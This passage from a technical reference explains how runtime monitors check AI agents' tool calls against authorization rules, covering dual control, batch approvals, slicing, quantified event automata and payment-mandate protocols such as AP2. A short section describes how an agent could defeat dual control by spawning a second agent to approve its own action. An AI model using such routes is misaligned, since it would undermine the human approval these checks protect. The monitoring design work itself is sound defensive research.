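The deputy u links the approval to the delegation, and the owner w links the delegation to the appointment. Each further link adds a variable, so a formula of this type covers only chains up to a fixed length. Palumbo and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a database language, and give authorization through a management hierarchy as one reason. A Datalog rule can refer to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length.

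### Two distinct witnesses: dual control

Dual control means that two different people must carry out the same step. For payments:

□ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ∃u ∃v ( u ≠ v ∧ ◆ approve(u, i) ∧ ◆ approve(v, i) ) )

Without the condition u ≠ v, Ann could be the value of both variables, and a single approval would satisfy the rule. Counting approve events isn't enough, because Ann may approve the same invoice twice. A rule that requires k different approvers needs k variables and k(k − 1)/2 inequalities, one for each pair, so a rule with four approvers needs six.

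GitHub repositories can require a minimum number of approvals before a merge. Once a repository enables Copilot's approvals, they count towards that number, so one person and Copilot could meet a requirement of two. If the company wants two people to approve, it has to include this condition in the formula, for example by adding human(u) ∧ human(v).

Different names also do not guarantee independent judgment. Separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, but it may fail for agents, according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes: "Agents can, by routing through each other." If an agent creates a second agent and has it approve, u ≠ v holds because their identifiers differ, even though one party controlled both decisions. A stricter rule could add ¬◆ spawn(u, v) ∧ ¬◆ spawn(v, u), where spawn(u, v) means that agent u created agent v. This rule still misses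 two agents with the same creator, so comparing the people responsible for the agents may be safer.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured how often coding agents actually need a second participant. They defined 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and worked out the smallest group of participants that could bring about each one. The results depended heavily on the settings:

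| System and setting | Achievable outcomes | How many need more than one participant |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, asks an AI reviewer for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | none |
| OpenCode, building or planning | 537 | none |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 473 |

Adding an AI reviewer to Gemini CLI's default setting further raised the number of participants needed, because outcomes that had needed the assistant and the user then also needed the reviewer. Additional agents do not always raise this number. In Codex, an agent that the assistant creates can do everything the assistant can. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication because it adds another way to act alone without requiring extra agreement.

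Few of these cases need a formula with two witnesses. In a session with one user, "the user confirmed" can refer to only one person, so the call and the session determine the participant, and the rule needs only universal quantifiers. The same is true with a single AI reviewer. A rule needs an existential quantifier when any of several people can approve, as in a company with several managers or a repository with several reviewers.

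### One witness for a whole batch

In the hardest class of rules, a "for every" comes after the "there exists". The stronger rule for paybatch(b) in the running example is one of these. It requires that one person approved every invoice in the batch: ∃u ∀i ( ◆ include(b, i) → ◆ approve(u, i) ). The weaker rule requires only that each invoice has an approver: ∀i ( ◆ include(b, i) → ∃u ◆ approve(u, i) ).

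Suppose batch b1 contains three invoices, and the trace is:

1. include(b1, i1)
2. include(b1, i2)
3. include(b1, i3)
4. approve(ann, i1)
5. approve(ann, i2)
6. approve(bob, i3)
7. paybatch(b1)

At position 7, the monitor can lay out the approvals as a grid:

| Approver | i1 | i2 | i3 | Approved every invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann | yes | yes | no | no |
| bob | no | no | yes | no |
| Has at least one approver? | yes | yes | yes | |

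The weaker rule requires at least one "yes" in every column, and it holds. The stronger rule fails because it requires a single row that is all "yes", and there is none. If Ann had also approved i3 before the batch payment, both rules would hold.

The order of the quantifiers determines whether the choice of approver may depend on the invoice. It may when ∃u comes after ∀i. Two people and three invoices then give 2³ = 8 ways to assign an approver to each invoice, and one of them (Ann, Ann, Bob) fits the trace. When ∃u comes first, the same person must approve all three invoices. There are only two ways to choose that person, and neither fits the trace.

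The stronger rule cannot be checked pair by pair, because every two invoices in a batch can share an approver even when nobody approved the whole batch. Suppose Bob approved only i1 and i2, Carol only i2 and i3, and Ann only i1 and i3. Each pair then has a common approver, but nobody approved all three.

The shortcut works when every item has exactly one value. For example, an airline rule that all flights in a reservation must be in the same cabin class can be written as "there exists a cabin class such that every flight is in it". Each flight has only one cabin class, so comparing the flights in pairs is enough, and the rule needs only universal quantifiers. An invoice may have several approvers, so the batch rule does not simplify in the same way.

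The two readings sometimes agree because of the order of events. Palumbo and colleagues monitored a coding agent that may publish its code only if every edit was followed by a passing security scan. Their rule lets different edits rely on different scans. If events happen one at a time, the latest of those scans comes after every edit, so one scan covers them all and the readings agree. The readings can differ when agents work in parallel. Suppose two agents each edit and scan their own copy of the code, and somebody then combines the copies and publishes the result. No single scan covered the combined code, even though every edit was followed by a passing scan.

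### How the tau-bench policies divide

The benchmark tau-bench tests agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline. It gives the agent a written policy for each, and Kamath and colleagues reprint both in full. The totals below come from applying the test to their rules, and the classification and count are original to this reference. A rule here means a condition on a tool call, counted once for each operation it governs. The count excludes background facts, instructions on how to word replies or when to hand over to a human, and sentences that repeat another rule.

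| Part of the policy | Rules | Universal only | Single-event witness | Shared witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: general rules | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Retail: cancel, modify, return, exchange | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline: general rules, booking, changes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline: cancellation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Airline: compensation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 48 | 43 | 2 | 3 |

No rule in either policy requires two distinct witnesses or a covering witness. Splitting the sentences into rules differently would change the total, but the same five exceptions would remain.

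Most of the universal rules compare the call with a record. For example, the agent may cancel only pending orders, a booking may include at most five passengers, and a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Rules that require the customer's consent are also universal, because the customer confirms the same action that the call then carries out. The rule that the agent must not cancel a trip if the passenger has already used any of its flights is universal too, because "any" is under a negation, so the rule requires every flight to be unused.

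The two single-event witnesses are minor. The retail agent must first find the customer's account by email address, or by name and postcode. A later call about an order identifies the customer but does not contain the email address the agent used. If the monitor can read the address from the customer's profile, the rule no longer needs this witness. The airline agent must learn the customer's reason before cancelling, but the cancellation call contains only the reservation number. The retail cancellation call includes the reason, so the retail version of this rule is universal.

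The shared witnesses are more demanding. A customer whose flight the airline has cancelled may receive a travel certificate, but a regular member qualifies only through a reservation that has insurance or is in business class. The call that sends the certificate contains the customer and the amount, and nothing about the reservation. For a regular member in economy class, and leaving out the amount, the rule is

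□ ∀c ( certificate(c) → ∃r ∃f ( ◆ owns(c, r) ∧ ◆ insured(r) ∧ ◆ contains(r, f) ∧ ◆ cancelled(f) ) )

Here c is the customer, r a reservation and f a flight, and each event stands for a fact the agent has looked up. Suppose the customer has two reservations. The first has insurance and its flight is on time. The second has no insurance and the airline has cancelled its flight. Neither reservation has both insurance and a cancelled flight, so the agent must not send a certificate. The rule for delayed flights adds one more event that must share r, because the agent must first change or cancel the affected reservation. The remaining shared witness is in the cancellation rule, which permits a cancellation if, among other grounds, the airline has cancelled a flight in the reservation.

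These rules are rare in the text but matter in practice. Palumbo and colleagues enforced similar policies on tau2-bench, a later version of the benchmark, and blocked 93 calls by the airline agents. They blocked 42 of these over cancellation eligibility and another 8 because checks required before compensation were missing or out of order. Not all of these calls depended on a shared witness, since a customer can also qualify for cancellation on other grounds, such as having booked within the last 24 hours.

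The customer-service policies probably lack dual control and covering witnesses because each tau-bench conversation has only one customer and one agent. The customer consents only to actions on their own account, and nobody else's approval is needed. An agent that pays a company's invoices or merges code works among several people who can approve its actions. Rules in those settings can involve such witnesses, as GitHub's rules about reviewers do.

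## Rewriting a rule so that slicing works again

A company that already runs a slicing monitor can often keep it by rewriting the rule without the existential quantifier. Numerical quantifiers, such as "at least two", also need rewriting because slicing has no formal account of them, as *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics* (2014) notes. Dropping a field takes the least work, because it changes only the rule. If that fails, the company can change the payment tool so that each call identifies its witness, or add trusted code that supplies the missing fact.

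### Dropping a field that the rule does not need

The central payment rule requires an approver but never refers to that person again. The author can therefore declare the approval event without the name, so that approve(ann, i1) and approve(bob, i1) both reach the monitor as approved(i1). The rule becomes

□ ∀p ∀i ( pay(p, i) → ◆ approved(i) )

The rewritten rule means the same as the original because "there exists" and "once" can change places. "Some person approved the invoice at some time" is equivalent to "at some time, some person approved the invoice". The company can still keep the names in its log for auditors.

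The payment number p also occurs in only one event, so the author can drop it too and slice by invoice alone. This repairs the false alarm about Bob's late approval, and the monitor again catches the payment that nobody approved:

| Trace | Slice for the invoice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| approve(ann, i1), pay(p1, i1) | approved, pay | passes |
| approve(ann, i1), pay(p1, i1), approve(bob, i1) | approved, pay, approved | passes |
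| pay(p3, i3) | pay | fails |

Every event now gives a value to i, the only slicing variable, so partial bindings no longer cause alarms.

The rewriting preserves the rule's meaning if the dropped variable occurs in only one event of the rule, even if the rule places conditions on that event. For example, if only approvals by humans count, the code that feeds the monitor can pass on approved(i) when the approver is human and leave out all other approvals.

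Revocations break this condition, because revoke(u, i) also contains u. Suppose the trace is:

1. approve(ann, i1)
2. approve(bob, i1)
3. revoke(ann, i1)
4. pay(p1, i1)

Bob's approval is still valid, so the payment is legitimate. Without names, the monitor reads "approved, approved, revoked, pay". Ann's revocation then cancels Bob's approval as well, so the monitor rejects the payment.

The version without names can refuse a legitimate payment, but it never allows a payment that the original rule forbids, because if nobody has revoked since the latest approval, the person who gave that approval has not revoked it either. A company with few revocations might accept these refusals and ask Bob to approve again.

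Counting approvals and subtracting revocations is a worse repair. If Ann accidentally approves i1 twice and then revokes once, the count is one although no approval stands, so the monitor accepts a forbidden payment. Dropping the approver's name also makes the rule too weak if the approver must have had authority, because one person could then give the approval while another had the authority.

### Making the call name its witness

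When several events share the witness, the payment call can identify it. Give each approval an identifier a, so that approve(a, i) records approval a of invoice i and revoke(a) withdraws it. The agent must cite an approval whenever it pays:

□ ∀p ∀i ∀a ( pay(p, i, a) → ( ¬revoke(a) S approve(a, i) ) )

All the quantifiers are now universal. Slicing gives the right verdicts because the payment supplies a value for every variable, so any slice that contains the payment also contains every event relevant to it. If the agent invents an identifier or cites an approval of another invoice, the slice contains a payment without a matching approval and violates the rule.

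The same change works for the batch rule that requires one person to have approved every invoice. If the call names that person, the rule becomes

□ ∀b ∀u ∀i ( paybatch(b, u) ∧ ◆ include(b, i) → ◆ approve(u, i) )

If different invoices may have different approvers, the call needs a list with one approver per invoice.

Dual control takes slightly more work because it needs two rules. The call pay(p, i, u, v) names two approvers, so the tool can check u ≠ v from the call alone. But classical slicing cannot handle a single rule that mentions both approve(u, i) and approve(v, i), because it allows only one list of variables per event name. One rule must therefore require u's approval and the other v's. They can safely be separated because the call already specifies both people.

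To name the witness, the company must change the tool's schema, meaning the list of arguments it accepts, and every program that uses the tool. The approval system must also give the agent the identifier, and the agent must keep it until it pays.

The third drawback is that the new rule is stricter: the agent must cite a valid approval, whereas the old rule only required one to exist. Suppose Ann gives approval a1 for invoice i1, Bob gives a2 for the same invoice, and Ann then revokes a1. The call pay(p1, i1, a1) fails, although a2 would have satisfied the old rule. The agent now has to search for a witness, as the monitor did before, and it may search badly. A gate can reduce this problem by returning the reason for the refusal, so that the agent can try again with a2.

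### What agent payment protocols require

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses this method with cryptographic signatures. A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to do. In the sequence described in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the verifier (the party that must check a purchase) asks for proof. The agent selects and presents a mandate, and the verifier tests whether it permits the action. A valid signature replaces an approval event in a log, so the verifier doesn't need to search a trace.

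AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires each completed mandate to link to a particular purchase by including a hash of the final checkout, which the merchant signs. The hash is a short code computed from the checkout's exact contents, so it no longer matches if someone changes the cart.

A user who wants the agent to shop alone instead signs an "open" mandate, which sets limits but doesn't name a particular checkout. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout with its own key and presents both. In the specification's example, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one named merchant and expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent closes it for a $199 purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, verifiers receive a closed mandate in either case. The payment therefore always identifies its authorization, so the rule can be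 written with only universal quantifiers.

Naming a witness has drawbacks in AP2 as well. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which shops can use together with AP2, had to define one request field for the checkout mandate and another for the payment mandate. AP2 does not cover how the agent picks a mandate, and if the chosen mandate does not approve the action, the verifier returns an error that the specification classes as terminal. The main specification suggests that a query language could eventually help agents find the right mandate.

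Delegated payment tokens are a simpler design. A token stands in for the customer's card and works only within set limits. In Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the required limits are a reason, a maximum amount, a currency, a checkout session, a merchant and an expiry time. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a looser token, with an optional identifier linking it to a cart. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires a maximum amount and currency, but no checkout or approval.

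| What the payment carries | Required link to a purchase | Limit on reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Closed mandate (AP2) | Hash of the signed checkout | One checkout |
| Token (Agentic Commerce Protocol) | Checkout session | One-time use only |
| Token (Stripe) | None | Maximum amount |

What a named witness proves depends on who created it. In Stripe's design, the agent issues the token and sets its limits, so the token shows what the agent granted to the seller but not that the buyer agreed. AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, to obtain the user's consent before anyone signs. Payment cards have no common equivalent yet. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

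### Letting trusted code supply the fact

If the agent can't be relied on to find the witness, a small, ordinary program between the agent and the monitor can do it. The program receives pay(p1, i1), looks up the approvals of i1 and adds the result to the event. Some agent rule languages, including that of Kamath and colleagues, have state lookups built in.

The program could add just "yes" or "no" to each payment event, depending on whether a database query finds an earlier approval, and the rule would then require a "yes". This works for every class of rule, since a database query can contain whatever quantifiers are needed. But it moves the existential quantifier into the query, where the monitor can't check it, so a mistake in the query would let unapproved payments through.

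It is better for the program to add the witness itself. It searches for a valid approval, fills in the parameter a, and passes pay(p1, i1, a2) to the monitor, which checks the citation against the trace as before. The agent doesn't have to know any identifiers, and its tool keeps the old schema. If the program finds a valid approval whenever there is one, the rewritten rule gives the same verdicts as the original. If the program makes a mistake, the worst result is a needless refusal, because the monitor still rejects a bad citation.

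Trusted code can also supply facts that have nothing to do with existential quantifiers. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The computer must decide before the vehicle arrives, so the time limit is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed. At 50 metres and 50 km/h, that is 3.6 seconds. Metric first-order temporal logic, a common language for timed rules, accepts only constants as time limits. The code that records the events therefore calculates the deadline and writes it into the request:

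request(r, t, t + D)

Here r is the request, t is the time it was made, and D is the time available. The check only has to compare the decision time with the deadline in the event. Nikou and colleagues did not run the rule on a temporal monitor because they reasoned that this would test their encoding rather than the contract behind it.

Looked-up facts can go out of date. In the same study, the roadside computer may grant the request only if a check of its software, called attestation, has found no tampering. The check runs every two seconds, so a "trusted" result may be two seconds old. Nikou and colleagues evaluated 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of the evidence, under a strict policy that the evidence may be no older than the time the vehicle has left. All 60 would be workable with instant decisions and fresh evidence. With the delays they measured, 46 were workable, and this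 fell to 24 when the check ran every ten seconds, the longest interval the system allows.

An approval can likewise lapse between the lookup and the payment. If the event carries only a "yes", the monitor can't detect that Ann has since revoked the approval. The event should therefore carry the approval's identifier, so that the monitor can find the revocation in the trace and reject the payment. For facts that leave no events in the trace, the program can add the time of the lookup to the event, and the rule can limit how old the lookup may be.

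### Single-use approvals

"There exists an earlier approval" does not limit how often the agent can use that approval. After approve(ann, i1), the central rule accepts pay(p1, i1), pay(p2, i1) and any number of further payments. A company that pays invoice i1 in two instalments may want a separate approval for each, which this rule does not require.

An obvious attempt is to require that no payment of the invoice has occurred since its last approval. This stops one approval from covering two payments, but it also rejects a legitimate trace:

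| Event | What the monitor remembers about i1 |
|---|---|
| approve(ann, i1) | an approval is available |
| approve(bob, i1) | an approval is available |
| pay(p1, i1) | no approval is available |
| pay(p2, i1) | error |

There were two approvals and two payments, but the monitor stores only whether an approval has arrived since the last payment. Bob's approval did not change that stored value, and the first payment used up both approvals.

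A monitor that counts would get this trace right. Roşu and Chen allow pushdown automata as well as finite ones, and a pushdown automaton can push a symbol onto its stack for each approval and pop one for each payment. This works if all approvals of an invoice are interchangeable. But suppose Ann approves a payment of up to €500 and Bob one of up to €100, and the agent pays €80 and then €400. Both payments are fine if the first uses Bob's approval. If the monitor matches the €80 payment to Ann's approval instead, only Bob's is left, and it is too small for the €400 payment.

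Naming the witness settles which approval each payment uses. Leaving out the invoice for the moment, single use becomes a universal rule that no two payments cite the same approval:

□ ∀p ∀q ∀a ( pay(q, a) ∧ ◆ pay(p, a) → p = q )

In this form, the rule still compares two payment events with different variables, which classical slicing can't do. Dropping the payment number helps again. The monitor slices by approval and invoice, and one automaton checks validity, revocation and single use together:

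| State of the approval | After approve | After revoke | After pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| not given | valid | not given | error |
| valid | valid | withdrawn | used |
| used | used | used | error |
| withdrawn | withdrawn | withdrawn | error |

If Ann's approval is a1 and Bob's is a2, one payment citing a1 and one citing a2 both pass, in either order, but a second payment citing a1 fails. The table relies on the approval system never issuing the same identifier twice and on each payment appearing in the trace only once. Agents and shops repeat requests when a connection fails, so the gate should discard any request that repeats an earlier payment number before it reaches the monitor.

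The gate should mark an approval as used when it lets the payment call through, and make it valid again if the payment is rejected. If the monitor instead waits until the payment has gone through to mark the approval as used, the agent can start two payments with the same approval and both will pass.

AP2 has the same rule for open mandates, but makes the agent's side responsible for following it. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every language model as a potential attacker, yet it permits but does not require payment providers to reject overlapping mandates. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having deterministic code in the agent's own software check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. A monitor at the payment provider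 could enforce single use independently if it observes every payment that could cite the mandate.

Some authorizations are meant for repeated use. An open mandate in AP2 can allow one payment a month up to twelve times, or set a total budget of $1,000. A slicing monitor can easily check the limit of twelve, because an automaton can count the payments within the mandate's slice. The budget is harder to check because slicing removes the amounts. Trusted code has to keep the running total and record in each payment event whether the new amount fits within the budget.

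## Writing the rule as a quantified event automaton

Classical slicing can't monitor a spending budget because its slices contain only event names, without the amounts. Quantified event automata, proposed by Barringer and colleagues, keep each event's data and can store parts of it, so the monitor can add up the payments. The automata also allow "there exists" in front of a rule, so a company can monitor the batch rule as written, without changing its payment tool.

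### Automata that store values

An event automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions carry event patterns instead of plain names. A transition can also have a guard, which is a condition for taking it, and an assignment, which changes stored values. For a mandate m1 with a budget of $1,000, three transitions are enough:

- From "unsigned", on sign(m1): set total to 0 and go to "within budget".
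- From "within budget", on spend(m1, a), if total + a ≤ 1000: add a to total and stay.
- From "within budget", on spend(m1, a), if total + a > 1000: go to "exceeded".

Every state except "exceeded" is accepting, meaning that a trace may end there without breaking the rule.

| Event | State | Total |
|---|---|---|
| sign(m1) | within budget | 0 |
| spend(m1, 400) | within budget | 400 |
| spend(m1, 500) | within budget | 900 |
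| spend(m1, 200) | exceeded | 900 |

The variable a takes a new value at every spend event, whereas total changes only through an assignment.

If no transition fits an event, the automaton stays in its current state. Barringer and colleagues chose this so that rule writers can leave out events irrelevant to the rule. But events whose transitions the writer forgot also have no effect. Here, a payment before the mandate is signed leaves the state unchanged, so a company that wants to forbid it needs to add a fourth transition.

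When several transitions match the same event, the automaton follows all of them, and it accepts the trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state.

### Quantifiers in front of the automaton

A quantified event automaton (QEA) is an event automaton preceded by a list of quantifiers. Replacing m1 with m and writing ∀m in front extends the budget rule to every mandate. The variables a and total stay unquantified, so each mandate has its own copy of the automaton with its own running total. A quantifier can have a guard too, such as u ≠ v, which excludes some values.

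To decide whether a QEA accepts a trace, one first needs the values that each quantified variable ranges over. These values form its derived domain, and they come from the trace itself. The automaton's alphabet A is its finite set of event patterns. For a trace τ and a quantified variable x,

Dom(x) = { the value x takes when e matches b : e is an event in τ, b is a pattern in A containing x }

For example, approve(ann, i1) matches the pattern approve(u, i), so it adds Ann to the domain of u and i1 to the domain of i.

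A binding θ then assigns one value to each quantified variable. Substituting these values into the automaton E gives a copy, E(θ). Projection selects the slice for θ, which contains exactly the events of the trace that match a pattern in the alphabet of E(θ). Unlike a classical slice, this slice keeps the events' data, because the unquantified variables still need values.

Finally, the quantifiers combine the copies' verdicts, from left to right:

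- ∀x holds if the rest of the list holds for every value in Dom(x) that satisfies the guard.
- ∃x holds if the rest of the list holds for at least one value in Dom(x) that satisfies the guard.
- Once every quantified variable has a value, E(θ) must accept the slice for θ.

### Dual control

Unlike a rule for classical slicing, a QEA can use one event name with several variable lists, such as approve(u, i) and approve(v, i). This works because projection only checks whether an event matches some pattern in a copy's alphabet, and the same event may match a different pattern in another copy.

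Dual control needs exactly this. Its quantifiers are ∀i ∃u ∃v with the guard u ≠ v, and its automaton has four transitions:

- From "no approval", on approve(u, i): go to "one approval".
- From "one approval", on approve(v, i): go to "two approvals".
- From "no approval", on pay(p, i): go to "failed".
- From "one approval", on pay(p, i): go to "failed".

Suppose Ann and then Bob approve i1, and the agent pays it. Both people are in the domains of u and v, and the guard leaves two pairs. With u = ann and v = bob, the automaton counts both approvals and accepts. With u = bob and v = ann, Ann's approval arrives before Bob's, so the automaton counts only Bob's and fails at the payment. The automaton can still require u to approve first, because the quantifiers cover both orders and only one pair has to succeed.

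If Ann approves twice and nobody else approves anything, the guard excludes the only pair, and the QEA rejects the payment.

### Voters, parties and candidates

Barringer and colleagues demonstrate alternation with their election rule, under which every voter must belong to some party and rank all of its candidates. The quantifiers are ∀v ∃p ∀c, for voter, party and candidate. The automaton moves through four states:

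1. Start, not accepting.
2. After member(v, p), accepting.
3. After candidate(c, p), not accepting.
4. After rank(v, c, r), accepting.

The rank r has no quantifier because its value doesn't matter. State 2 is accepting because a voter need not rank people who are not candidates for the party.

In their trace, Tom joins the red party and Ali the blue one. Jim and Flo then stand for red and Don for blue. Tom ranks only Jim, and Ali ranks Don. Two voters, two parties and three candidates give 12 bindings:

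| Voter and party | jim | flo | don |
|---|---|---|---|
| tom, red | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| tom, blue | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| ali, red | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| ali, blue | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Five of the 12 copies accept. The rule requires each voter to have at least one row in which every copy accepts. Ali has one, but Tom does not because he never ranked Flo, so the QEA rejects the trace. If rank(tom, flo, 2) arrives next, Tom's first row is complete and the QEA accepts. Six copies still reject at that point, all for parties that the voter never joined, and each would be an alarm under JavaMOP's reading.

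The automaton handles its events in only one order. If Flo had become a candidate before Tom joined the party, Tom's copy would have been in state 1 and ignored her candidacy. It would then have ended in state 2 and accepted, although Tom never ranked her. If a rule's events can come in any order, its automaton needs transitions for each order.

### The batch rule as an automaton

The batch rule, under which one person must have approved every invoice in the batch, has the same quantifier pattern: ∀b ∃u ∀i. Ann may approve an invoice before or after the agent puts it in the batch, so the automaton has to allow both orders:

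- From "new", on include(b, i): go to "waiting".
- From "new", on approve(u, i): go to "approved".
- From "waiting", on approve(u, i): go to "approved".
- From "waiting", on paybatch(b): go to "failed".

Every state except "failed" is accepting. A copy in "new" stays there on paybatch(b), because its invoice isn't in the batch. A copy in "approved" stays there on every event, because an approval never lapses under this rule.

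Consider again the trace in which batch b1 contains i1, i2 and i3, Ann approves i1 and i2, Bob approves i3, and the agent pays. One batch, two people and three invoices give six bindings:

| Person and invoice | State before paybatch(b1) | State after it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ann, i1 | approved | approved | accepts |
| ann, i2 | approved | approved | accepts |
| ann, i3 | waiting | failed | rejects |
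| bob, i1 | waiting | failed | rejects |
| bob, i2 | waiting | failed | rejects |
| bob, i3 | approved | approved | accepts |

Three copies accept, but neither person has accepting copies for all three invoices, so the QEA rejects the trace. If approve(ann, i3) comes before the payment, four copies accept, including all three of Ann's, and the rule holds. If it comes after the payment, it changes nothing, because no transition leaves "failed".

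In the original formula, the choice of u is inside "always", but here it is in front of the automaton. The two versions agree as long as the agent pays each batch only once. Suppose the agent pays b1 when it contains only i1, which Ann has approved. The agent then adds i2, Bob approves both invoices, and the agent pays b1 again. The formula accepts this, with Ann as the witness for the first payment and Bob for the second. The QEA rejects it because no one person had approved every invoice in b1 at the time of each payment. Giving each payment attempt its own batch number removes the difference.

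### Monitoring one event at a time

Taken literally, the definitions need two passes over the trace, one to collect the domains and one to run the copies. That works for a finished log, but a gate needs a verdict before the next call. Barringer and colleagues therefore also describe a single-pass method, which keeps the same kind of table of bindings and states as JavaMOP.

In the batch example, include(b1, i1) creates a partial binding that leaves u open. The next two events create similar bindings for i2 and i3. When approve(ann, i1) arrives, the monitor combines Ann with all three to form the first three complete bindings. The one for i1 moves to "approved", and the other two inherit "waiting". Bob's approval adds the remaining three in the same way.

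A complete binding has a value for every quantified variable, and only complete bindings count towards the verdict. If the table has no entry for a complete binding, the monitor treats its copy as still in the start state. Partial bindings supply history to later bindings. When the agent pays b1, the partial binding for b1 and i1 also moves to "failed", which would raise an alarm under the plain slicing definition but doesn't here. If Dave approves his first invoice a week later, his binding for b1 and i1 starts in "failed", which is correct because he hadn't approved i1 before the payment.

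The number of complete bindings can become a problem. *MARQ* (Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard, 2015), which describes a monitoring tool for QEAs, gives the maximum as the product of the domain sizes. A company with 200 batches, ten approvers and 5,000 invoices could have 200 × 10 × 5,000 = 10 million complete bindings, even if each invoice belongs to only one batch. Most of these combine a batch with an invoice it never contained. They still have non-empty slices once the agent pays the batch, because paybatch(b) belongs to the slice of every binding with that b. A monitor can avoid storing many of them if it recognises that they can't affect the verdict.

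### When nobody has approved anything yet

The acceptance definition contains a trap for rules with "there exists". Suppose the log so far contains only one event:

1. include(b1, i1)

The agent has paid nothing, so the batch rule holds. But the domain of b is {b1} and the domain of u is empty. "There exists u" is false over an empty domain, so the QEA rejects the trace. If Carol then approves i99, an invoice unrelated to the batch, the domain of u contains Carol and the QEA accepts.

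The single-pass method gives the same verdict because it collects the same domains. Barringer and colleagues call such a rejection weak because a later event can reverse it. However, a gate that treats every rejection as a refusal would never let the agent start its first batch. Dual control has the same problem while the log contains only one approver, because no pair satisfies the guard u ≠ v.

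The central payment rule, ∀p ∀i ∃u, needs "there exists" to be false over an empty domain, so it would be a mistake to repair this by making it true there. If the log contains only pay(p3, i3), there is no approver, and the QEA correctly rejects the payment that JavaMOP's "full-binding" option let through. The batch rule behaves differently because include(b, i) adds b to its domain before any payment requires an approver.

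The simplest remedy is a placeholder. The code that feeds the monitor begins every trace with approve(nobody, none), an approval of an invoice that doesn't exist by a person who doesn't exist. The domain of u is then never empty:

| Trace after the placeholder | Copy for b1, nobody and i1 | Verdict of the QEA |
|---|---|---|
| include(b1, i1) | waiting | accepts |
| include(b1, i1), paybatch(b1) | failed | rejects |

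Dual control needs two placeholder people. The company could instead begin the trace with an event for each employee who may approve invoices, but this creates more bindings.

A gate can also avoid the trap by using the verdict only when the agent proposes a payment. If the batch contains an invoice and the log contains no approver at that moment, the payment breaks the rule. The only remaining error is that the gate refuses to pay an empty batch when nobody has approved anything, which would matter to few companies. The placeholder is better for finished logs, since a log may end before the agent has paid anything.

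Rewriting the rule as a ban doesn't help. "There is no batch such that every person has missed some invoice" has the quantifiers ¬∃b ∀u ∃i. With no people in the domain, "every person has missed some invoice" is trivially true, so the QEA again rejects the trace.

### Choosing a witness without a quantifier

An unquantified variable can take a new value during the trace, and an automaton can follow several paths at once. Together, these features can replace some existential quantifiers, including embedded ones. The stricter payment rule is an example, since it requires an approval that nobody has withdrawn. Its QEA needs only ∀i, with u, w and p unquantified:

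- From "none", on approve(u, i): go to "held".
- From "held", on approve(w, i): stay and keep u.
- From "held", on approve(w, i): stay and set u to w.
- From "held", on revoke(w, i), if w = u: go to "none".
- From "none", on pay(p, i): go to "failed".

Every state except "failed" is accepting. Each path tracks one approver. When somebody else approves, the path splits into one that keeps the old approver and one that switches to the new one. Keeping the old approver requires its own transition because the automaton leaves a path unchanged only when no transition fits the event.

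| Event | State of each path |
|---|---|
| approve(ann, i1) | held by ann |
| approve(bob, i1) | held by ann; held by bob |
| revoke(ann, i1) | none; held by bob |
| pay(p1, i1) | failed; held by bob |

One path survives, so the QEA accepts. If Bob had also revoked before the payment, no path would have survived.

The witness can change from one payment to the next. Suppose Ann approves i1, the agent pays a first instalment, Ann revokes, Bob approves, and the agent pays a second instalment. This follows the rule, and the automaton above accepts it. A QEA with ∀i ∃u would reject it, because Ann's copy fails at the second payment and Bob's fails at the first. Adding ∀p in front would also fix that version by giving each payment its own approver, but it would need more bindings.

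Reger and colleagues use the same idea to speed up monitoring, but they remove an existential quantifier only when it comes last in the list. Without this restriction, u could become unquantified in the batch rule, leaving the list ∀b ∀i. Each invoice's copy could then rely on a different approver, which is the weaker batch rule.

In their example, every publisher who sends messages to subscribers must get at least one reply. The rule uses the quantifiers ∀p ∃s and the events send(p, s) and reply(s, p). They drop ∃s and leave the automaton unchanged. But under the definitions of Barringer and colleagues, an unquantified variable takes a new value at each match, so the shorter version also accepts a reply from a subscriber to whom the publisher never sent anything. The two versions agree only if such replies never occur. Otherwise, the automaton has to store the subscriber's name, compare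 it with the name in the reply, and follow a separate path for each message.

### What MarQ supports and how fast it is

MarQ, the tool that Reger and colleagues describe, checks finished logs as well as running Java programs. It supports universal and existential quantifiers, guards on quantifiers, unquantified variables and a negation in front of the whole quantifier list. Users can also choose what happens in each state when an event fits no transition. In a "skip" state the automaton stays where it is, as in the original definition, and in a "next" state it fails.

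MarQ gets much of its speed from using simpler algorithms for simpler rules. On a trace of a million events about 5,000 resources, the basic algorithm took about 96 seconds, while a version specialised for the rule being checked took 0.106 seconds. Most of the speedup came from looking up states directly by the value of the rule's only quantified variable. The specialised versions don't cover rules with more than one quantified variable. The batch rule has three, so it would have to use the general algorithm.

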